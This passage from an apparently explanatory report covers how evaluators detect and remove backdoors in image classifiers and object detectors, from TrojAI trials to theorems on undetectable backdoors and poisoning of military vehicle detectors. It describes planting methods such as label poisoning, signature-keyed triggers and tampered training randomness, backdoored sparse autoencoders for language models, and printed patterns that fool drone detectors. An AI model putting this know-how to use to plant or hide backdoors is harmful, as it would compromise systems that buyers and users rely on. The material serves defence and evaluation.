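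Sridhar also shows two altered photographs that changed an ordinary bottleneck model's label but not the hardened model's. Two examples can't establish a success rate. A buyer offered a model hardened this way should ask for its robust accuracy, measured with a strong search for pixel changes that cause errors.

### Generating images that excite a class

TCAV and bottleneck models need someone to name the concepts in advance. Feature synthesis generates images that strongly raise a class's score, which can suggest concepts nobody has thought of. The simplest version starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels while the weights stay fixed.

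The result often looks like noise too, so most tools restrict what they can produce. Some penalise fine speckle, some use an image generator, and some make a patch that has to work in many photographs. The feature-level patches described earlier combine the last two approaches.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, introduced SNAFUE, a tool that looks for real pictures instead. It first generates patches that fool the classifier, then searches about 265,000 ordinary pictures for those that produce similar activity inside the network. It pastes the closest matches into photographs and keeps the ones that best fool the classifier. This automates the copy-and-paste attacks that people had designed by hand.

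It also gives success rates, which the earlier examples lacked. Between classes that an ImageNet network easily confuses, 6.9% of the 50,000 pictures SNAFUE selected produced the target label at least half the time, as did 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class itself. Between clothing and traffic objects, which look very different, only one of 1,000 selected pictures worked that often.

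### Can people identify a planted backdoor?

The same paper tested whether feature synthesis helps people find backdoors. The team planted twelve in one network that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which lowered its clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Attack success rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A green star makes a wallet an orangutan | 92–98 |
| Style | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a ruler | 82–100 |
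| Natural object | A fork makes any picture a cicada | 31–43 |

They then ran nine feature synthesis tools on the network and kept the ten best images from each tool for each backdoor. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another group of 100 saw the images from all nine tools. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best tools were SNAFUE, the two that made feature-level patches, and one that generated whole images for the target class. TABOR, which adds further constraints to the Neural Cleanse search, was among the worst. People who saw all the tools' images did best overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

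People using the best tool scored 49%. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. The 49% is an average, and results varied widely between kinds of trigger because none of the tools worked on styles. If people were only guessing on the four style triggers, they scored about 67% on the other eight.

The test was in some ways easier than an evaluator's job. The tools were aimed at the attacked class, and at the source class if the backdoor had one, and the correct trigger was always among the options. An evaluator would have to run the tools on every pair of classes and recognise the trigger without a list.

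Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools on images that already contained a patch trigger. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the score changes, consistently highlighted the patch better than a simple edge detector.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held the following year on the same network. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, beat the 49% record with a better method for generating feature-level patches. Style triggers remained very hard to identify.

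The competition also asked entrants to find four secret triggers, all natural objects, given only the classes they produced. The table shows their guesses.

| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
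| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Some of SNAFUE's wrong guesses may reflect natural associations instead of the planted ones, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Both entries that found all four triggers compared the suspect network with a clean one, which helps to remove such associations.

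TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that needs no pictures of the concept. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction inside the suspect network. It then ranks words by how much more they affect a class's score in that network than in a clean one. The entrant got the words from a language model, which listed terms similar to each ImageNet class.

### Finding a backdoor's direction

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents, and nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find backdoors in language models. It runs a clean model and a backdoored version of it on the same prompts, all containing the trigger, and picks out the features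 whose activity differs most between the two. An evaluator who had the trigger and a clean version of the model would already know most of what the method is meant to find.

The evaluator also shouldn't use the supplier's autoencoder. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered autoencoder can add a backdoor to an otherwise unchanged language model.

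For image classifiers, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, use a simpler method. They run the same images through a backdoored model with and without the trigger and average the difference in a layer's activity. This gives a single direction, *r*. They then remove that direction from the weights that write to the network's main internal state:

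*W*_new = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*,

with *r* scaled to length 1. Across 33 models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image.

Karayalçin and colleagues don't offer this as a defence, because it requires knowing the trigger. It could still help an evaluator who already suspects the orange stripe. The evaluator would add stripes to ambulance images, compute *r* and remove it. If the model then classified striped ambulances correctly and its other answers barely changed, that would be good evidence that it had a separate internal response to the stripe.

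### Tampering with the concept examples

An adversary can make a concept test give false results without changing the model. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge slightly altered the example pictures that define a concept, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. This could make stripes seem unimportant to a network that recognises zebras, or corgis seem important to one that recognises honeycombs. Alterations made for one network often worked on others, so the adversary may not need access to the model under test.

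Brown and Kvinge call the examples a single point of failure, because a few dozen pictures can determine the result for every image the evaluator tests. For the vehicle model, someone who altered the pictures of orange stripes could make the stripe appear harmless. Even random noise changed the results in their experiments, so a poor camera could cause a similar error by accident.

The usual significance test doesn't protect against tampered concept examples, because it repeats the procedure with new random pictures but keeps the same concept examples. The tampering still worked across 70 sets of random pictures. The evaluator has to repeat the procedure with different concept examples, preferably from another source. If the results differ, the evaluator should investigate the pictures before drawing any conclusion about the model.

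The evaluator should guard the examples the same way as the test images. Guarding them is easier than protecting a whole training set because there are so few. Fresh examples won't help if the adversary can alter every source the evaluator uses, but doing that requires much more access.

### What concept tests add to behavioural tests

A concept test can reveal a problem before it changes any of the model's labels. Suppose the vehicle model classifies every test ambulance correctly, but red crosses have no consistent effect on its ambulance score. The model may be relying on something else, such as the hospital car parks where most of the ambulances were photographed. A behavioural test would reveal this only if it included ambulances photographed elsewhere.

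Concept tests can also cover far more concepts than anyone could stage or photograph. With a method like TextCAVs, the evaluator could try 2,000 words on each of the twelve ordered pairs of vehicle classes. Those 24,000 tests could produce about 1,200 false alarms at the 5% level. It would make more sense to run paired tests only on the five words for each pair that differ most from a clean model, which would require editing 600 pictures at ten images per word.

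Evaluators should judge the model by the paired tests, because these measure the label the user will get. If adding an orange stripe makes the model label ten out of ten ambulances as military trucks, the model has a serious fault even if the concept test found nothing. If a concept test suggests a problem but no label changes, the evaluator should try stronger versions of the concept and other settings before dismissing the result.

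A good result on the concept tests is weaker evidence. The word list may not include the trigger, and CLIP may represent an overhead view of it poorly. Some triggers, such as a slight warp of the whole image, may have no useful name.

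## Measuring how reliable the detection methods are

An evaluator who searches a model for a backdoor and finds nothing needs to know how often the search misses one. To measure this, the evaluator has to run the search on models already known to have or lack a backdoor.

### Trials with planted backdoors

To test a detector, organisers train some models on clean data and others with a backdoor, then check whether the detector can tell them apart. Test teams in TrojAI, the IARPA programme, built 19,264 models for this purpose, roughly half of them with backdoors. About 6,800 were image classifiers and 900 were object detectors. The rest handled text, controlled simulated agents or looked for malicious software.

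NIST ran the trials in rounds, each normally with three sets of models. Teams developed their detectors on the training set, which came with the answers. NIST kept the test set secret but let each team submit a new detector about every 12 hours. A team that resubmits this often can gradually tune its detector to the test models by keeping whatever changes raise its score. NIST also kept a secret holdout set to check for this.

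The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted automatic tools, and that teams given copies of the test models could have solved some cases by hand.

The organisers also have to check that each planted backdoor works. A failed backdoor may leave few traces, and counting it as a working one makes the detector look worse than it is. In one TrojAI round of language models, the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Across the programme, NIST set aside more than 28,000 further models that were surplus or did not meet its accuracy criteria.

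The trial models should have the same network design as the model under suspicion. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by how clear a trace they left in a network's internal features. The rankings for two convolutional networks were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order). The correlation between one of those networks and a vision transformer was only 0.35.

A trial of query-only detectors should report the number of queries as well as the verdicts. Hwang and Seok constructed two artificial sets of models that had the same attack success rates but needed different numbers of queries, and the gap in queries grows without limit as the sets get larger.

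### Scoring the verdicts

A TrojAI detector gives each model a probability of having a backdoor. Suppose two detectors judge the same six models.

| Model | Truth | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 2 | Backdoored | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Backdoored | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.10 |

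With a threshold of 0.5, each detector catches two of the three backdoors and raises one false alarm. A lower threshold would catch more backdoors but could raise more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUC (or ROC-AUC) used earlier is the area under this curve. It equals the share of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, that the detector ranks correctly. Both detectors rank eight of the nine pairs correctly, all except models 3 and 4, so both have an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89.

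Cross-entropy also takes account of how confident the detector was:

CE = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ],

where *p* is the detector's probability and *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The first detector scores 0.41. The second scores 0.86, worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time. Three-quarters of its total penalty comes from model 4, where it was almost certain and wrong.

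TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, with a target of 0.345, half the score for guessing. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. This improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling models apart, so the programme switched to AUC.

Two detectors with the same AUC can still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. Suppose detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean one and the other 10% below every clean one. Detector B scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored one and the rest below. Both have an AUC of 0.90, but A can catch 90% of backdoors with no false alarms, while B catches none until it has wrongly flagged 10% of clean models. A buyer should ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they can accept.

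Small differences in AUC can also be due to chance. With 144 backdoored and 144 clean models, the standard error of an AUC of 0.90 is about 0.02, so a trial of that size can't reliably distinguish a detector with an AUC of 0.91 from one with 0.92.

### False alarms and overfitting

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Some detectors flagged clean models that were bad at recognising something. Others found patches that happened to fool clean models, as an evasion search does, and wrongly reported them as planted triggers. The organisers tried to prevent both errors by making their models as accurate as they could and training them to resist adversarial alterations, but the teams still had to add their own filters.

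The test team at Johns Hopkins University took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. Across twelve rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% by round.

These models tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models, although not in every round. The organisers used adversarial training as a precaution, but it may have caused some of the false alarms. This matters for the earlier advice to order an adversarially trained model, because a trial that includes only ordinary clean models could underestimate the false-alarm rate. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and adversarial training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because half of the misjudged models in one round came from just one of the eleven datasets.

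Detectors also overfitted the training models. In the February 2021 round, Purdue's team had 1,007 image classifiers to train on. Its first detector did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The fifth did worse than those three on the training models but better on the other two sets, and met the target. Reese and colleagues examined three teams' results from this round and found no sign that the teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test set, since the detectors did about as well on the holdout set.

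A detector can avoid this kind of overfitting and still work only on models like those in its own round. The test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models. SRI's detectors from February 2021 did well on that round's models but not on those from August or December 2020. Some of Purdue's also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. A buyer's vehicle classifier will probably differ from any of these models more than the rounds differed from one another.

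Weaker backdoors can also defeat a detector that has a perfect score. In a 2024 round that used language models, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.0 on a test set of only 12 models. The test team then tried these detectors on models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round that used question-answering models, the same change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who needs only one ambulance in three to be misclassified might well settle for a weaker trigger, so a trial should include models with weaker triggers.

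For the December 2020 image classifiers, the test team combined five detectors from three teams using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This forest performed better on the holdout models than the best forest built from a single team's detectors, with a cross-entropy of 0.149 compared with 0.233. The teams' detectors must therefore have made partly different mistakes.

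### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker planting one. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural trojan. Their example is a classifier of overhead images that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An adversary who discovered this could build a football pitch on a military base to try to make the classifier label it a school.

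They also looked for natural trojans in a real classifier, which they had trained on satellite photographs of about 60 kinds of place. They split the images of each kind by a property such as time of day and compared the error rates:

*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √( *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′) ),

where *p* and *p*′ are the error rates in the two groups, *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of images, and *p*\* is the error rate in both groups together. A *z* beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance. For military facilities, *z* was −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 compared with all others, and −15.5 for a band of longitudes from 30° to 60° east.

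The team tried many time windows and longitude bands and reported the most extreme results, but that selection alone can't explain numbers this large. It is less clear what the model was responding to. Many imaging satellites pass overhead at about the same local time, so if the recorded times are in UTC, the hour is partly a measure of longitude. Bases in that region may also look different from bases elsewhere.

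Another experiment compared natural weaknesses with planted ones. The test team computed patches to fool clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Patches that covered most of the sign usually worked on both. Patches as small as the planted triggers sometimes had very high success rates on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted behaviour. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of the highly successful patches produced that trigger's label. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses were generally milder than planted ones and don't seem to have distorted the programme's scores. But they designed their triggers to work almost every time, and a planted trigger that worked half the time would be harder to tell from a natural weakness.

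Even a perfectly reliable trigger doesn't reveal anyone's intent. Suppose a bribed labeller marks 100 striped ambulances as military trucks, and an honest labeller at another company makes the same 100 mistakes because the stripe looks like an army marking. If the two companies use the same images, settings and random numbers, they get the same model, so no test of the model could show which labeller was dishonest. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the labeller's messages or payments.

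A buyer should treat both an honest mistake and a planted backdoor as faults, because the harm is the same and an enemy who discovered the mistake could exploit it just as easily. Intent still affects what the buyer should do next, because a supplier who planted one backdoor may have planted others.

If a detector flags a clean model because it has found a real and serious shortcut, the trial counts this as a false alarm, even though a buyer would want to know about the shortcut. The organisers could require each detector to output the trigger it found, test that trigger on new images, and report separately the false alarms that turned out to be real weaknesses.

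### What a verdict means when backdoors are rare

Half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but the share among models that buyers receive is unknown and probably much lower. Suppose it is 1%, and a detector catches 90% of subverted models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
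| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models are subverted, so a positive verdict is right about 8% of the time. In a trial where half the models have backdoors, the same detector's positive verdicts would be right 90% of the time. A negative verdict is still useful. Only 10 of the 8,920 models that pass are subverted, so passing lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

A stricter threshold makes a positive result more convincing but a negative one less reassuring. If the detector flagged only 1% of clean models but also only 60% of subverted ones, a positive result would be right 38% of the time, and a model that tested negative would still have about a 0.4% chance of being subverted.

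Testing the flagged models again with a second detector can help too. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 subverted models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so a model flagged by both would have a 45% chance of being subverted. Real detectors are probably not independent, given how often several TrojAI teams misjudged the same clean models. A paired test on new images, using the trigger that the first detector found, would be better.

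These figures hold only if the detector works as well on the attacker's backdoor as it did on the ones in the trial. An attacker who knows which detectors the buyer uses can choose a backdoor that those detectors tend to miss, and the risk after a negative verdict would then be close to the original 1%.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors would pass any practical test. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in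 polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The theorem has two main versions, depending on what the tester can see.

| | Query access | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker tampers with | The finished model, by adding a hidden check | Only the random numbers used in training |
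| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called planted clique, are hard |
| Can someone who sees an altered input and its original copy the trick? | No | Yes |

The query version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally.

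A tester is very unlikely to find a valid signature by luck. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ had one, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of success. The trigger searches described earlier don't help, because they improve a pattern step by step. An almost valid signature fails as completely as a random one, so the search can't measure its progress. The proof shows that anyone who could efficiently find an input with a valid signature without the key could also forge signatures.

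Reading the weights doesn't make the input easier to find, but it might reveal the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check in this version, so comparing the network with its published design, as recommended earlier, could expose it.

In the full-access version, the company uses the agreed algorithm and data but hides a pattern in the random numbers for the first layer, so there is no added part to find. To distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. This also limits what a search for altered inputs can show. Even if an honest training method produced a perfectly robust model, a dishonest company could supply one that no efficient test could tell apart from it but that could be fooled on every input.

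### How far the theorems reach

The full-access proof doesn't cover networks whose first layer is trained, as it is in most image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the key gives its owner no special power.

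Their own theorem covers deep networks only if the first layer is fixed and random and compresses *n* input values to *m*, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the company take any input and find a quite different one that gets almost the same output. This is closer to the widened category discussed earlier than to a trigger that changes a label.

No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* values to *m*, Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) can be at most √(*m*/*n*), leaving out smaller factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values to 100, that limit is about 0.1.

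These theorems rest on different assumptions, and a faster algorithm for a hard problem wouldn't necessarily affect them. The query version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They can't exist if P equals NP (that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), but nobody has proved whether it does. An algorithm that solves a logic problem such as 3-SAT in less than exponential but more than polynomial time wouldn't contradict any of the assumptions, and an attacker could respond to it by using longer keys. For example, if breaking an *n*-bit key took 2^√*n* steps instead of 2ⁿ, a 16,384-bit key would be as secure as a 128-bit key is now. Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't refute the query version either, since an attacker could use another.

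An efficient algorithm for lattice problems would do more damage, because it would undermine the lattice version and let anyone find the pairs of inputs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe. But honestly trained models of that design also contain such pairs, so finding one still wouldn't show that someone had planted a backdoor.

The most encouraging reply is Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which shows that an attacker who can only poison labels can't hide a trigger rule this well, because the poisoned model has to learn the rule from a limited number of labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get a model that responds to the same inputs. If the attacker's method produces a backdoor that misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy will disagree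 with the true rule on at most 5% of inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the trigger rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result doesn't help an evaluator who has no examples of the trigger. An evaluator who already has 100 images of striped ambulances, each marked as setting off the backdoor, has little need for a theorem to find the stripe. The result also doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the full-access theorem. It covers the bribed labeller in the vehicle example but may not cover a dishonest supplier.

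### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a form of randomised smoothing blocks any backdoor that depends on input changes much smaller than the added noise. It wouldn't stop the orange stripe, and an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

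Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at about the same size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves it unchanged. If a buyer retrained such a network on clean images, the backdoor would remain.

The buyer can also control the training more closely by supplying the random numbers and requiring the company to prove that it ran the agreed procedure. Such proofs take the company much more work than the training itself, and they don't help a buyer who relies on the company to choose the data and the method.

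TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors in its last year, and Reese and colleagues cite this theoretical work as evidence that the approach was viable. One of the programme's methods, SEAM, retrains a model on random labels until it forgets both its proper task and any backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. The programme scored such methods by their fidelity:

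fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before).

If a repair lowered the vehicle model's attack success rate from 97% to 5% and its accuracy from 97% to 94%, the fidelity score would be 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.92. A late-2024 round on language models used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy, and the best entry scored 0.52.

A repair can also lower the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor. If 1% of models are subverted and a buyer repairs every model as a precaution, 99 out of 100 repairs will risk that loss with no backdoor to remove.

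## What the tests have shown in military target recognition

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on traffic signs, faces and everyday photographs. Military vehicles are harder to study because few public images of them exist, and the published experiments are small.

### How this use differs

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, points out that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. The best-known public collection of military radar images, MSTAR, covers only ten types of vehicle. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 2,814 training images and 2,503 test images. The test images include 195 of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle.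 Even if a model mistook none of those 195 for a truck, it could still make that mistake on up to 1.5% of BMP-2s, according to the formula used earlier for error-free tests.

Developers fill the gap with synthetic images, which *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025) describes as increasingly common in training. They also use public datasets and models, and Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO say that building a military detector without these is sometimes impossible. An evaluator therefore has to ask who wrote the simulator, who trained the public model and who labelled the photographs.

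The opponent also controls much of what the camera sees. The TNO team doubts that an enemy could alter pixels inside a well-defended military system. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They add that an enemy who did get into the network could do worse things than fool a classifier. That leaves physical changes such as paint, panels and reflectors.

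Military users often combine several kinds of sensor, so a radar may still detect an object when a printed pattern fools the camera. But this helps only if the software combines the sensor data well. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. An evaluator should test the combined output as well as each classifier.

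### A failure without an attacker

In the Air Force case, developers gave an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

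This model was brittle, meaning it couldn't cope with conditions outside a narrow range. Nobody had attacked it. The second test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Changing one at a time, as in the paired tests described earlier, would have shown which.

Users could not see the fault in the program's confidence scores, so an evaluator should also check those scores under unfamiliar conditions. An evaluator could also mistake a natural fault like this for a planted one, unless they compared the model with one trained on trusted images that had the same gaps.

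### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues deliberately attacked their own models. They built a dataset called MilCivVeh from public sources, with 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled vehicles in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Most of the images show vehicles from ground level, and the vehicles are fairly large in the frame.

The attack was a version of BadDet, an existing method for poisoning object detectors. The team blended a colourful square patch into the corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the images. Both detectors had already been trained on everyday pictures. If the attack worked, adding the patch to a new picture would make the detector label a civilian car as a military truck, which is a reversed category.

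The table shows results for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned (%) | F1 on clean images (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0 | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 |
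| YOLOv10 | 0 | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 40 | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 |

This is a poor backdoor. The BadNets triggers worked more than 90% of the time and hardly changed overall accuracy. Here, the trigger failed most of the time even with 30% of the images poisoned, and the poisoning lowered the F1 score by more than eight points, which a buyer with a correctly labelled test set would notice.

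Even these success rates may overstate what the patch did. The poisoned detectors also labelled many cars and tanks as military trucks when there was no patch, often at a similar or higher rate. A fairer measure would be

effect of the trigger = (share given the attacker's label with the patch) − (share given that label without it),

which in many of these tests must have been close to zero or negative. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, seem to have caused most of the errors.

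It isn't clear why the attack needed such a high poisoning rate, when other researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers by poisoning 0.3% of the images. The dataset may be part of the reason, because the original BadDet experiments with YOLOv3 poisoned 30% of the images and reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two larger collections of everyday photographs. The position of the patch may also matter, because the sticker in BadNets was on the sign itself, while in this attack a patch in the corner had to change the labels of vehicles elsewhere in the picture.

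The percentages also make the gap look larger than it is. Thirty per cent of MilCivVeh is at most 437 images, and the CIFAR-10 experiment that used 0.3% corrupted 150, so one dishonest labeller could easily corrupt enough images in either case.

Liezenga and colleagues warn that the danger would be much greater if someone adapted the stealthier attacks on classifiers, which need less poisoned data and leave the labels correct. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, takes a step in this direction with a clean-label attack whose trigger is a real object in the scene.

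### AutoDetect against other detectors

The TNO team also designed AutoDetect, which searches the training images for patches. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on ordinary photographs.
2. Run a small set of clean images through it and measure the average error in every 25-by-25-pixel square.
3. Fit a bell curve to those errors.
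4. For each suspect image, find the square with the largest error and flag the image if that error is far above the usual range.

An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild ordinary scenes should rebuild an artificial pattern poorly. The table gives the AUC for detecting images with a 25-pixel patch in a random position.

| Method | MS COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
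| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

MS COCO and VOC2007 are the collections of everyday photographs. PAD was designed to find and remove patches, and PaDiM to find defects in manufactured products. Three other product-inspection methods did no better than guessing on MS COCO, so the team didn't test them further. The comparison between TRACE and AutoDetect is rough because TRACE's developers reported its figures themselves and TRACE examines how a trained detector responds to an image.

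AutoDetect was much worse at finding small patches. On MS COCO, its AUC was 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel ones. Smaller squares raised these to 0.831 and 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches could poison a model, but when they poisoned 30% of the images for YOLOv10, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size, at 39.4%. The wrong labels may also explain that result, but it is a reason not to ignore small patches.

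The user also has to set a threshold, and the team suggests the 95th percentile of the bell curve or higher. At the 95th percentile, AutoDetect may not flag 5% of clean images, because it compares the worst square in each image with a curve for single squares, and an image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 87,616 overlapping squares. The evaluator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on clean images from the same source. Fitting the curve for MilCivVeh took only 99 images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

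AutoDetect would probably miss the poison in the invented vehicle data, because a plain orange stripe is easy to reconstruct and the stripes are painted on the roofs, so they have no pasted edges. In the TNO tests, a patch showing a banana on a white background was harder to detect than a high-contrast chessboard.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, by Yu and Chopra of the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, studies how physical changes to a vehicle's appearance affect a classifier. They altered 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley, an infantry fighting vehicle, and the M1064 mortar carrier, and photographed them with a smartphone. A Bradley at this scale is about 19 centimetres long, so a tester can repaint it in minutes and photograph it from any angle. Such models are a cheap way to find markings worth trying on a real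 vehicle, but they can't show whether a marking would still be visible through haze from several kilometres away.

A RAND team attached printed patterns to a real Jeep or laid them along its route, then filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models it was attacking. When it added the patterns digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero in all three models. The printed patterns made the models get the Jeep's location wrong when the drone flew low, but stopped working above about 100 feet.

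RAND concludes that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields to fool distant aircraft, and so could protect only things that rarely move. But the size needed depends on the camera, because a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. A powerful lens at 25,000 feet might show a Jeep as clearly as RAND's drone did at 100 feet. RAND's argument is strongest for models that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, because the pattern blurs while the model can still recognise the vehicle.

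RAND also calculates that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the model identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This is the average interval at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the failures would probably come in bursts with longer gaps between them.

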